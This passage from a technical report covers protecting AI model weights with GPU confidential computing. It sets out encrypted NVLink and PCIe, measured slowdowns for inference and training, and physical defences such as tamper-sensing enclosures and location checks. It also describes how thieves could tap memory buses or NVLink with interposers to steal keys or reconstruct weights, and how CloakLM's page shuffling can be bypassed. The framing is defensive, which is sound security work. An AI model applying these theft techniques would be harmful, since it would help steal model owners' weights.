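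These lists don't protect against an operator who taps a listed machine. With TEE.fail, the operator gets a signing key that the broker accepts, and with DDRop, the listed CPU signs a false measurement. The owner's remaining defence is to control who can open the server. Fitting an interposer usually requires switching the server off, so the broker can at least refuse a machine that comes back from unexplained downtime until someone the owner trusts has looked inside it.

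## Running across many GPUs and measuring the cost

NVIDIA first released its confidential mode for one GPU per virtual machine, which is enough for the 70 GB model in the earlier examples. But a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB, which is more than twelve H100s can hold. Several GPUs then have to work on every token and send each other intermediate results, which gives an operator with physical access more wires to tap.

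### Splitting the weights

Tensor parallelism, a common way to split a model, gives every GPU a slice of each table of weights. Suppose a layer has to compute 3 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 23, where 3 and 2 are weights. One GPU holds the 3 and gets 15, another holds the 2 and gets 8, and neither can continue until they have exchanged and added these numbers. This step is called an all-reduce. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that it happens after each of the two main blocks in every layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 160 all-reduces for each token.

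Other ways of splitting a model need fewer exchanges. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of whole layers, so activations move between GPUs only where one GPU's layers end and the next one's begin. Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs and sends each token's activations to the experts selected for that token.

### Plaintext NVLink on Hopper

Protected PCIe, the mode for several Hopper GPUs, encrypts what crosses PCIe but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. It requires NVIDIA driver version 570 or later and CUDA 12.8 or later. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) explain that it assigns a server's whole group of connected GPUs to one tenant. This keeps other tenants and the host's software off the NVLink links, but not someone who attaches a physical probe to them. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to the NVLink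 wires, or to the NVSwitch chips that connect them, might read or alter the traffic, though they did not attempt such an attack.

During inference the tap would mostly record activations. If each list of activations has 8,192 numbers of two bytes, 160 exchanges come to about 2.6 MB per token, not counting each GPU's separate partial results. The weights stay where they are, but activations reveal something about them. In the example above, a thief who knows that the activation was 5 and sees the result 15 can work out that the weight is 3. Real blocks combine thousands of weights with steps that are harder to reverse, but a thief could still train a copy of each block on its recorded inputs and outputs. This should be easier than imitating the whole model from its answers alone.

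Sometimes the weights do cross NVLink. A server may load weights onto one GPU by copying them from another, or move experts between GPUs to balance the work. Some training methods spread the weights over all the GPUs and collect each layer just before using it. A tap would then record the weights directly. An owner who has to use Hopper can reduce the risk during inference by loading every GPU over encrypted PCIe and switching off weight transfers between GPUs.

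### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic between up to eight GPUs in one HGX server. It also lets a provider divide the server among tenants in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, tested this on a server with eight B300s. Two tenants with two GPUs each ran at the same time, and each saw only its own GPUs. Data moved between one tenant's two GPUs at 510 GB/s, and the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on.

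That report comes from NVIDIA's own software. None of the outside tests described here tapped an NVLink wire to check that it carried ciphertext. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, states that it assumes the security works and measures only the performance overhead.

Yin and Wang also found that a tenant can't verify Fabric Manager, the host program that groups the GPUs and sets the routes between them. No attestation report covers the routes either, so the tenant has to rely on encryption to protect misdirected traffic. The GPUs encrypt data before it reaches the switches, so a hostile operator who misdirected it should get only ciphertext.

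Encrypting NVLink also prevents the switches from doing additions for the GPUs. On Hopper, NVSwitch chips can add up the partial results in an all-reduce, which saves the GPUs work. Blackwell's confidential mode treats the switches as untrusted and gives them only ciphertext, which they can't add, so the GPUs have to do the additions and send more data to each other.

A job that uses more than eight GPUs has to send data between servers. GPUs normally exchange data directly with a network card, using GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go through the CPU at both ends. They did not measure the resulting slowdown.

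### A protected rack

For larger models, NVIDIA offers the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that it describes as a single security domain spanning 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them. The rack has up to 288 GB of memory per GPU, or almost 21 TB in total. The previous generation used NVIDIA's Grace CPU, and NVIDIA's comparison table lists confidential computing as not available on it. Vera supports confidential computing, so NVIDIA can supply both the CPU and GPU sides of the TEE.

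StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) says data is encrypted in transit on every bus in the rack. This doesn't show whether the Vera CPU avoids the weaknesses of Intel's and AMD's memory encryption. Its memory is on replaceable modules, so buyers should ask whether the CPU changes the encryption with every write and detects old data. They should also ask whether the new switches can still add up results in confidential mode.

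The table separates what NVIDIA offers from what outsiders have tested.

| System | Encrypted links | Availability | Outside tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper with several GPUs | PCIe | Supported since driver 570 | Speed on eight H200s |
| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | PCIe and NVLink | Supported for up to eight GPUs | Speed on eight B200s and eight B300s; separation of two tenants |
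| Vera Rubin NVL72 | All links in the rack, as announced | Systems shipping; NVIDIA lists Rubin as supported | None |

NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin is "ramping into full production" and that manufacturers are shipping systems. It also promises nearly the speed of unencrypted operation, but its pages give no measurements for Rubin. A buyer should ask to see attestation and a speed test on a complete rack, because a shipped rack doesn't prove that the provider's software can run all of it in confidential mode.

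NVIDIA has also added a way to use confidential computing on a dedicated server without dividing it into virtual machines. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that this product, Confidential Bare Metal, launched on 21 October 2026 and lets developers run frontier models on other companies' servers. According to NVIDIA, the model's owner operates and verifies the environment, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. The owner still needs to find out which physical attacks the environment protects against.

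### Giving the GPU access to private memory

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs need the staging buffer because they can't read the confidential virtual machine's private memory. A newer design lets an approved GPU read that memory directly, and hardware at both ends encrypts the link.

Two standards make this possible. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware and detects changes to it. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential virtual machine. Intel calls its CPU support for this design TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO.

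Gu and colleagues describe how a GPU would join a virtual machine. A trusted component on the CPU's side opens an authenticated session with a trusted component in the GPU. The CPU-side component checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU. Once accepted, the GPU marks its PCIe packets as trusted, and the IOMMU lets it reach only the memory that the virtual machine has opened to it.

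This removes the slow software encryption and gives programmers fewer chances to leave data unprotected by mistake. But the virtual machine has to trust the GPU with its private memory, so accepting a false or compromised GPU becomes more dangerous. It also doesn't protect against a tapped CPU memory bus, because the weights and keys still pass through the CPU's memory.

Software support has lagged behind the hardware. The first Linux code for PCIe link encryption and device authentication arrived in version 6.19 in February 2026, with more planned for later versions. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that TDISP was not yet shipping for their combination of Intel CPUs, B200s and NVIDIA's 595 driver. A provider that advertises direct access should therefore name the combination of CPU, GPU, kernel and driver versions that supports it.

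### TEEs on other accelerators

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA sold the first commercial GPU with confidential computing. Researchers have also designed TEEs for IPUs, AI processors made by Graphcore, and for NPUs, chips built only for neural networks. These researchers could generally change the hardware more freely than those who work on GPUs.

AMD's SEV-TIO covers only the CPU's end of the connection. An AMD Instinct GPU in a server that supports SEV-TIO is a TEE only if the GPU itself also keeps the host out of its memory, signs attestation reports and supports TDISP. A buyer should ask AMD whether the exact GPU model meets each requirement.

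In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on Google's own TPU chips and is meant to keep users' data private even from Google. Google owns the weights, the chips and the data centres, so the service is little evidence that another company could rent TPUs and hide its weights from Google.

### Where the time goes

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured 1,570 trillion operations per second with the mode on and 1,574 trillion with it off. A chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications that never involved the CPU took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. The GPU reads plaintext from HBM, so it has nothing to decrypt while it computes.

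Telling the GPU what to do costs much more. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on a B200, sending the command to start one kernel took 15.7 microseconds with confidential mode on and 3.45 without it. The added time for each step of text generation is then roughly

added time = number of commands × 12 microseconds

Running Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, in the serving program vLLM took about 185 commands per step, so the formula predicts an added 2.2 milliseconds per step. With a batch of eight, the measured increase was close to the prediction at 2.3 milliseconds, from 4.5 to 6.8. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, although the CPU spent only 0.5% of its time on encryption.

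Software can avoid most of these commands by using a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of kernels and starts all of them at once. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long with separate commands, but only 1.04 times as long with one graph.

Another delay comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. Serving software normally prepares the next step while this copy runs. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program that requested it, and the GPU sits idle. NVIDIA's changes to SGLang, another serving program, move the copy to a separate thread so that the main program can continue.

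The cause of the delay between GPUs is less clear. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Since Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, encryption can't explain most of the delay, and they suspect the GPU's firmware. For the 70 GB model split over eight H100s, reading the weights takes about 2.6 milliseconds per token, and 160 exchanges would add 1.4 to 2.1 milliseconds.

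Verma and Drean expect this delay to be hard to remove in software. But Asad and Grunseid saw no slowdown when eight B200s served a single request, the case where a fixed delay should matter most. They used a patched version of SGLang with its own all-reduce code, so good software can apparently avoid much of the delay.

Encryption reduces NVLink's bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 18% less bandwidth for direct copies between B200s. They report a loss of about 10% for all-reduce, but their figures show a drop from 185 GB/s without confidential mode to 156 GB/s with it, which is a 16% loss.

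### Loading 70 GB again

The earlier figure of 17.5 seconds for loading the 70 GB model came from early H100 software, which encrypted about 4 GB/s. Newer systems are faster, though the CPU still does the encryption.

| Transfer from CPU to GPU | Rate | Time for 70 GB |
|---|---|---|
| H100, early software | about 4 GB/s | 17.5 s |
| B200, one program | about 10 GB/s | 7 s |
| B300, ordinary memory | 15 GB/s | 4.7 s |
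| B300, several processes together | 34 GB/s | 2.0 s |
| B300, confidential mode off | 56 GB/s | 1.3 s |
| PCIe 5, nominal rate | 63 GB/s | 1.1 s |

The B200 figure comes from Asad and Grunseid, the figure for several processes from Yin and Wang, and the other two B300 figures from Verma and Drean. About 7 seconds is a reasonable updated estimate for one GPU with simple loading software, but the range is wide. Asad and Grunseid also give a rate of only 3.5 GB/s, which would mean 20 seconds.

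Following the usual advice for GPUs can make loading slower in confidential mode. Programmers normally "pin" memory, which fixes it in place so that the GPU can fetch from it quickly. But Verma and Drean found that pinned memory reached only 4 to 11 GB/s in this mode, slower than the ordinary memory in the table. Adding CPU threads doesn't help either, because roughly one CPU core does the encryption for each GPU session. Yin and Wang got more speed by opening several sessions, called contexts, on the same GPU.

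The choice of loading program can affect loading time more than encryption does. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 63 GB, onto a B300 GPU. The default loader took 287 seconds, and their own took 8.4 seconds because it used eight contexts prepared in advance. Both runs had confidential mode on, so the 34-fold difference measures the improvement in the loader, not how much encryption slows loading.

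### Measured slowdowns for inference

The results below all compare the same model and software with confidential mode on and off. The mode includes the CPU's protection as well as the GPU's. "Patched" means the serving program has NVIDIA's changes for confidential mode.

| Model | Requests at once | GPUs | Software | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 | HGX B300 | SGLang, patched | 1.0 to 7.5% | NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* |
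| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 32 | 4 B200s | SGLang, patched | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 8 B200s | SGLang, patched | 2.8 to 3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 | 1 B200 | SGLang, patched | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 | 1 B200 | SGLang, unpatched | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 128 | 1 B300 | vLLM | 21% | Yin and Wang |
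| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 1 B300 | vLLM | 11 to 22% | Verma and Drean |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 to 32 | 8 B300s | vLLM | 30 to 48% | Verma and Drean |

The overhead varies more with the software than with the GPU. Yin and Wang reduced the performance loss for Qwen3.6-27B from 21% to 9% by changing one setting in vLLM so that it no longer tried to overlap copying with other work. A provider that quotes a low overhead should therefore say which serving program it uses and whether it has the patches.

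Hopper loses less performance than Blackwell with the same kind of software. On one H200, a Hopper GPU, Verma and Drean found that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8% and Llama 3.3 70B lost 1%. A larger model keeps the GPU busy for longer between commands, so the fixed delays matter less. Blackwell computes faster, so the same delays take up a larger share of the total time.

Serving more requests at once usually reduces the loss with unpatched software, for the same reason. With patched software on several GPUs, it can increase the loss. Asad and Grunseid found no loss on eight B200s with one to eight requests, but 5.4% with 64 or more, because the GPUs were exchanging more encrypted data. The loss was also larger for short answers, because reading the prompt involves heavy traffic between GPUs and a short answer spreads that overhead over fewer tokens. With 32 requests at once, the loss was 14.4% for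 answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048.

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its table covers fourteen combinations of load and prompt length, and the loss was 2% or less in only two. The loss averaged about 5% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 3% for prompts of 8,192. These losses are still low, and Asad and Grunseid's results support them for patched software.

All these results come from companies that sell GPUs or confidential computing, though three of the four published large slowdowns as well as small ones. Many results are from single runs. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main tests five times per setting and estimated the noise in their single runs at about 2 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. An owner planning capacity could reserve 5 to 10% for patched software that generates long answers. For anything else, they would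 need to test their own workload before relying on less than 30%.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues in which swapping models took longer in confidential mode. An owner who serves many models from a few GPUs faces that delay at each swap.

### Measured slowdowns for training

Training needs more communication between GPUs, because they have to agree on changes to the weights after every step.

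| Model and type of training | GPUs | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200s | 18% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200s | 32% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300s | 21% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300s | 30% less throughput | Verma and Drean |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | Steps 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
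| The same model, mostly 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | Steps 24% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 8 B200s | Steps 11% longer | Asad and Grunseid |

Neither study gives the batch sizes for these runs. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, slows down more because the GPUs do less arithmetic per step but need almost as many commands. Training with 8-bit numbers slows down for a similar reason, since it shortens the arithmetic but not the communication. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training overhead as 10 to 13%, which leaves out their 8-bit result.

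*GPU Confidential Computing*, a blog post, contrasts a performance loss of under 7% for inference on Hopper with a slowdown of up to 41 times in a 2025 study of distributed training. The tests on complete confidential systems in the table show no slowdown close to 41 times. Verma and Drean note that the only earlier study of several Hopper GPUs used emulated drivers, which may not behave like NVIDIA's own.

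### Encrypting data before the GPU asks for it

Encryption slows a model most when the model doesn't fit in GPU memory and its weights have to cross PCIe repeatedly. In the earlier example of a 100 GB model on an 80 GB card, the GPU had to fetch 30 GB for every token, which took nearly half a second at PCIe's nominal rate. At an encrypted rate of 10 GB/s, the same transfer takes 3 seconds.

PipeLLM reduces this delay by encrypting data before the GPU needs it. Because of the message counter described earlier, a block encrypted as message 42 is useless if another block has to be sent first. PipeLLM therefore predicts which data the GPU will request and in what order. It keeps the encrypted blocks in protected memory until it has confirmed the prediction, because releasing a wrongly numbered block could reuse a count and weaken the encryption. PipeLLM reports a throughput loss on an H100 of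 less than 19.6% for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters, compared with up to 88% for a 66-billion-parameter model without it.

*LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, ISCA 2026) addresses unified memory, in which the driver moves pages between CPU and GPU memory whenever the GPU needs them. Moving pages this way is even slower than ordinary loading, because a single thread in the operating system's kernel encrypts them at about 1.3 GB/s. At that rate, the 30 GB in the example would take 23 seconds per token. Yet the driver was idle 87% of the time on average, waiting for the GPU's next requests.

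LÆGIS uses this idle time to encrypt pages in advance. It gives each 2 MB block its own encryption number and keeps a list of these numbers in HBM, so the GPU can decrypt the blocks in any order without LÆGIS having to predict it exactly. The list takes only 8 MB in each memory stack. The design relies on NVIDIA's assumption that nobody can read or alter HBM.

With LÆGIS, programs ran 2.22 times as fast on average as in ordinary confidential mode, and 2.74 times as fast when the driver also fetched neighbouring pages more aggressively. The confidential baseline is slow, so these gains don't mean that LÆGIS is faster than an unprotected GPU. Yang and Jog measured the existing system on real hardware but tested their own design in a simulator, using general programs such as matrix multiplication and image filters. LÆGIS also needs changes to the GPU, so an owner can't install it on an H100.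 For now, the simplest remedy is to rent enough GPU memory to hold the whole model.

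## Guarding the server against physical access

Someone who can open the server can fit an interposer to the CPU's memory bus, and no setting in confidential mode prevents this. Intel and AMD exclude the attack from their threat models, and the equipment for one version of it, TEE.fail, fits in a briefcase. Whoever runs the building therefore has to prevent it, starting before the server arrives.

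### From delivery to disposal

Someone who intercepts a server during delivery may have days alone with it, while a technician has minutes. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want operators to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They also want buyers to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host cannot access their memory, that attestation works and that the firmware check rejects unsigned code.

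Sampling works well for finding a fault in a whole batch but poorly for finding one doctored server. If one server in a delivery of 100 contains a hidden interposer and staff examine ten, they have a 10% chance of finding it. Opening every server and comparing its memory slots with photographs of a clean one takes longer but would catch a visible device. It would not catch a backdoor inside a chip, so the same draft calls for chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture.

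The next step is to control access to the room. Under the draft standard, staff enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that admits one person at a time. Only people with the highest of five clearance grades may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors' technicians, needs an escort who stays with them and logs what they do. A provider that can't apply these rules to a whole hall could apply them to one locked cage, with two keys held by different teams. For systems that run the most valuable models, the draft also requires shielded racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion in power. This addresses attacks like the one in *Kraken*, which measured a GPU's emissions from a metre away.

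Cameras mostly provide evidence after the event. One that covers the aisle shows who opened a rack but may not show what they did inside it. The draft bans cameras from protected rooms under a rule about conferencing equipment, so an operator who adopts it must decide whether surveillance cameras are exempt. It relies on door and motion sensors for alarms, and requires guards to respond within 5 minutes if secret material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Running GPUs arguably fall under the 5-minute limit. Neither limit helps much against a technician with a valid badge, because they don't set off an alarm.

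A sensor inside the server can report that someone has opened it. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) mentions lid switches and light sensors as existing options. The sensor needs its own battery, because a technician usually switches the server off before opening it. It must also send its log somewhere the host's administrators can't edit it.

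Tampering is hardest to notice during repairs, when people expect to see a server open. A replacement memory module can arrive with an interposer attached, and a GPU returned by the manufacturer may have been outside the operator's control for weeks. Operators should treat both as new deliveries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests pairing components so that they check each other's identifiers and don't work with a swapped part. Pairing would block a substituted module, but probably not an interposer underneath the original one.

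Google physically destroys storage media when it retires them, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. For model weights, the CPU deserves at least as much attention as the disks, which should hold only ciphertext, because a retired CPU can still sign valid attestation reports. Someone who buys the server second-hand can take as long as they need to tap it and steal the signing key, then pose as one of the owner's machines if the CPU's ID is still on the key broker's list. The owner should delete the ID before the server leaves the building.

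### Enclosures that erase their keys

Hardware security modules protect secrets even when an attacker has physical possession of the module. A typical design surrounds the electronics with a mesh of fine conducting tracks, and a sensor circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. If a drill cuts a track or joins two together, the measurement changes and the module erases its keys. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature. Temperature matters because chilling a chip can preserve the data in its memory.

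The US standard FIPS 140-3 grades such protection. The table follows a summary by atsec (2019), a security-testing company.

| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque covering that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case or coating that resists direct probing, with detection and response at covers and doors |
| 4 | Detection and response all the way round, plus protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults |

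At Level 3, a manufacturer can either build in protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages or prove by testing that they do no harm. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that Level 4 requires the built-in protection and extends detection from the openings to the entire enclosure, so an attacker can't drill through a side wall without being detected.

In April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted four devices on sale with the top rating, from IBM and Private Machines. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) covers one of them, the ENFORCER R1, under the older FIPS 140-2. The R1 manages keys for other computers and erases its own secrets as soon as someone tampers with the case. Its successor was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025). An owner of weights can therefore buy this protection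 for the key broker today. No public attack has broken the current devices, but one did break an older IBM model, and according to *Technical Options*, states can probably defeat even the best enclosures.

### Wrapping a GPU server

A key broker produces little heat, whereas an NVIDIA B200 can produce 1,200 watts. Eight of them can produce 9.6 kilowatts, and all that heat has to leave through a wall that is supposed to have no gaps. *Technical Options* proposes several ways to remove it. Air could pass through metallised foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, while a radio sensor checks the foam's shape. Coolant pipes could cross the wall through a similar barrier. The coolant could also circulate entirely inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, which avoids the holes but adds another heat exchanger.

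Repairs are a bigger problem, because an enclosure is safest if nobody ever opens it. If each GPU has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, a sealed server with eight GPUs has a 34% chance of at least one failure that year, and a sealed rack with 72 has a 98% chance. The operator could install spares in advance and leave the broken GPUs in place. This works better in a rack like NVIDIA's NVL72, where switches connect all the GPUs, than in a grid like Google's TPUs, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

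Erasing a key isn't enough to protect the weights on a GPU, which holds the whole model in plaintext. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests deleting the key that a GPU needs to start up, but this leaves the weights in its memory until the charge in the memory cells fades. The enclosure would have to overwrite them. At full memory speed, an H100 could overwrite its 80 GB in about 24 milliseconds, which at 700 watts takes 17 joules, little enough for a capacitor to supply. NVIDIA would have to provide an overwrite command that works during an attack.

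Some designs avoid the battery by deriving the key from the enclosure's electrical properties, using what is called a physically unclonable function (PUF). A hole in the enclosure changes those properties, so the key is lost. Deriving the key can take seconds, so a running server would still need faster sensors.

Seals that only show tampering afterwards are cheaper. *Technical Options* describes them as useful for verifying agreements about AI development, because a cheater would have to tamper with many machines and somebody would probably notice. They are less useful against weight theft, because a thief needs to tamper with only one server and will have taken the model by the time an inspector finds the broken seal.

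### Sensing intrusion by radio

A radio sensor needs no mesh, so an operator could add it to an existing server. One antenna inside the case transmits a signal and another receives it. The signal bounces off every component on the way, and even a thin metal needle changes the received signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) reports detecting probes in a running 19-inch server during a ten-day test.

Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested a newer version in a desktop computer. A robot pushed a needle 0.3 mm thick 20 mm deep through each of 250 holes in the lid in turn. The system detected every insertion with a bandwidth of 7 GHz, but a signal that wide can interfere with licensed radio services. With a bandwidth of 20 MHz, it missed 77.2% of the insertions. In these tests, the case also contained a panel of 64 small reflectors, kept in one fixed setting. Software can switch the reflectors to redirect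 the waves. When the team used random settings, the share of missed needles at one frequency ranged from 36% to 70%. The panel also makes the wave pattern unpredictable, which matters if an attacker has built a copy of the server for practice.

The experiment had no false alarms only because the team set the threshold at the largest change they had measured without a needle. That is little evidence of how often false alarms would occur in a data centre, where fans, heat and vibration also change the signal. Even if a new run of 250 checks produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 1%. At one check a minute, each server would then raise about 14 false alarms a day, and the service would hardly run if every alarm erased the keys.

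### Detecting a device on the memory bus

A sensor on the memory wiring could detect an interposer even if the case sensor missed the visit. Each wire has an impedance, its resistance to a fast-changing signal, and wherever the impedance changes, part of the signal bounces back:

reflected share = (Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁)

Here Z₁ is the impedance before the change and Z₂ the impedance after it. If an added connector lowers the impedance from 50 to 45 ohms, about 5% of the signal returns, with its sign reversed. The echo's delay gives the distance to the connector. Signals travel about 15 cm per nanosecond on a circuit board, so an echo that returns after one nanosecond comes from 7.5 cm away. A chip could record the echoes while the server is known to be free of tampering and look for new ones later. *A High-Performance, Reconfigurable, Fully Integrated Time-Domain Reflectometry Architecture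 Using Digital I/Os* (2021) describes such an instrument, built from a chip's ordinary digital pins.

Servers already make a related measurement called memory training. At start-up, the firmware tries different timings for each memory wire until data arrives reliably. An interposer that lengthens the path by 1 cm delays the signal by about 67 picoseconds, a third of the time one bit lasts at 4,800 million transfers per second, so the trained values should shift. But they would also shift after a change in temperature or a legitimate repair, and a host that controls the firmware could report the old values. This check would help a remote owner only if the CPU made the measurement itself and signed it.

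Other researchers look for changes inside a chip package. In *ChipletQuake* (2025), one chip in the package estimates the impedance of its neighbours and of the silicon carrier beneath them, then compares the result with recordings from a trusted sample. Each check uses randomly chosen sensors and frequencies, so an attacker can't replay an old answer. *InterPUF* (2026) times signals along many paths through the carrier. Each check takes a few clock cycles, so the chip can repeat it often. Neither method would detect a device between a server's memory module and its slot, because that is outside the package.

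*Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* (2021) proposes identifying memory repeatedly while the computer runs, in case someone swaps a part after the start-up check. But a passive interposer leaves the genuine memory in place, so the memory could still pass these checks. No published experiment appears to have detected an interposer on a server's DDR5 bus or on a data-centre GPU, so operators can't yet rely on electrical monitoring for either.

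### Tying key release to a place

The key broker can at least refuse servers that aren't in a known data centre. Google has added such a check for its TDX virtual machines, described in *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. The broker takes the CPU's unique ID from the certificate that comes with the attestation report and looks it up in a public registry. The entry gives the machine's zone and the date when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. The report also contains a hash of the virtual machine's project number, zone and instance ID, which ties the report to that virtual machine.

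The lookup takes a single web request, and Flashbots has added it to its own verification software. Flashbots would still prefer Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, because any hosting company could use it. Google's example entry gives only a region, "us-central1", so an owner who requires the server to be in a particular building needs a more detailed register. Owners with their own data centre can record each CPU's rack next to its ID on their list of approved CPUs. The ID doesn't change when somebody moves the server, so staff have to check the register against the racks from time to time.

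A project also called Proof of Cloud, but separate from the *Proof of Cloud* paper, sends human witnesses to confirm which provider controls a given machine. Checking every CPU in person doesn't scale, according to the Ritual developer's essay. When the essay appeared, the project had specified automatic checks and continuous monitoring but had deployed neither.

Physics provides a check that doesn't depend on anybody's register. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) measures how long signals take between a server and landmarks with known positions. Nothing travels faster than light, so the server can't be further from a landmark than

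distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Signal timing can test a server's claimed location against landmarks, which are machines with registered positions. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of one millisecond puts the server within 150 km of the landmark. A claimed location outside any landmark's circle is therefore false. This could expose a server that claims to be in Frankfurt but is in Singapore. In a test with 169 landmarks, one seemed to answer impossibly fast because its registered position was wrong, and the method discarded it as inconsistent with the rest. Confirming a position to within 300 metres would take a round trip of two microseconds, far less than an ordinary internet connection needs, so the method would not detect a server moved to a workshop across the road from the data centre.

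A location register, like any list of approved machines, fails if a thief steals a registered server's signing key. The timing check has a similar weakness because it locates whichever machine responds, so the thief could put the stolen key on a rented machine near the right building.

### Scattering weights in GPU memory

The owner can make a raw copy of GPU memory hard to read. *CloakLM* (Jain et al., June 2026) does this in software. It loads layers in random order, as described earlier, and spreads their contents over unrelated 2 MB pages of physical memory. The GPU's address tables keep track of the pages, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with dummy traffic to slow down an attacker who is copying data across it.

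Jain and colleagues assume that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy, and that the attacker sees only raw memory or bus traffic. CloakLM therefore does not protect against a cloud administrator with root access, the attacker that confidential mode is designed to keep out.

They tested it on L40S GPUs.

| Measurement | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pages still together, Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 2% |
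| Model rebuilt from a memory copy in about eight hours | Up to 11 GB | Not feasible even at 64 MB |
| Time to copy out 48 GB over PCIe | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Extra loading time, 8 billion parameters | None | 9.1 seconds |
| Extra loading time, 30 billion parameters | None | 35.5 seconds |

At an estimated 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, the 70 GB model would take about 77 seconds longer to load. Once loaded, it ran at normal speed. Rearranging the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and doing so once every 1,500 steps had no noticeable effect on performance. In confidential mode, the dummy traffic would probably add more overhead, because the CPU would have to encrypt it.

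Shuffling the pages gives weaker protection than the number of possible orders suggests. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways, but each page still contains about two million weights in plaintext, so a thief can place the pages one at a time. If the model is a lightly adapted version of an open one, each page will closely resemble a page of the public model, which reveals its position. The 70 GB model has some 33,000 pages, so comparing each with every page of the public version takes about a billion comparisons, which a computer can do easily. A thief can't make this kind of gradual progress against AES, because a nearly correct key doesn't decrypt any of the data.

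An attacker could get around CloakLM in two more direct ways. GPUs usually keep their address tables in their own memory, so a complete copy of that memory may include the tables that show the correct page order. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read these tables. The GPU also still reads the pages in the order of the layers, so someone who can record live memory traffic with its addresses sees the correct order on every pass. CloakLM is a reasonable extra on a GPU without confidential mode, but it doesn't replace encryption or a locked rack.

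### Ten unsupervised minutes

Suppose a cloud provider's technician has a valid badge and ten minutes alone at a rack where one server runs the 70 GB model. The technician wants to fit an interposer to the CPU's memory for a colleague with root access to use later. TEE.fail takes 15 minutes, according to the Ritual developer's essay, but DDRop takes only a few.

| Measure | Effect on the visit |
|---|---|
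| Inspection on arrival | Misses it, because the server was clean when it arrived |
| Two-person rule | Stops it, unless both people are involved |
| Rack lock | Stops it if the technician has no key for that rack; an electronic lock also records the opening |
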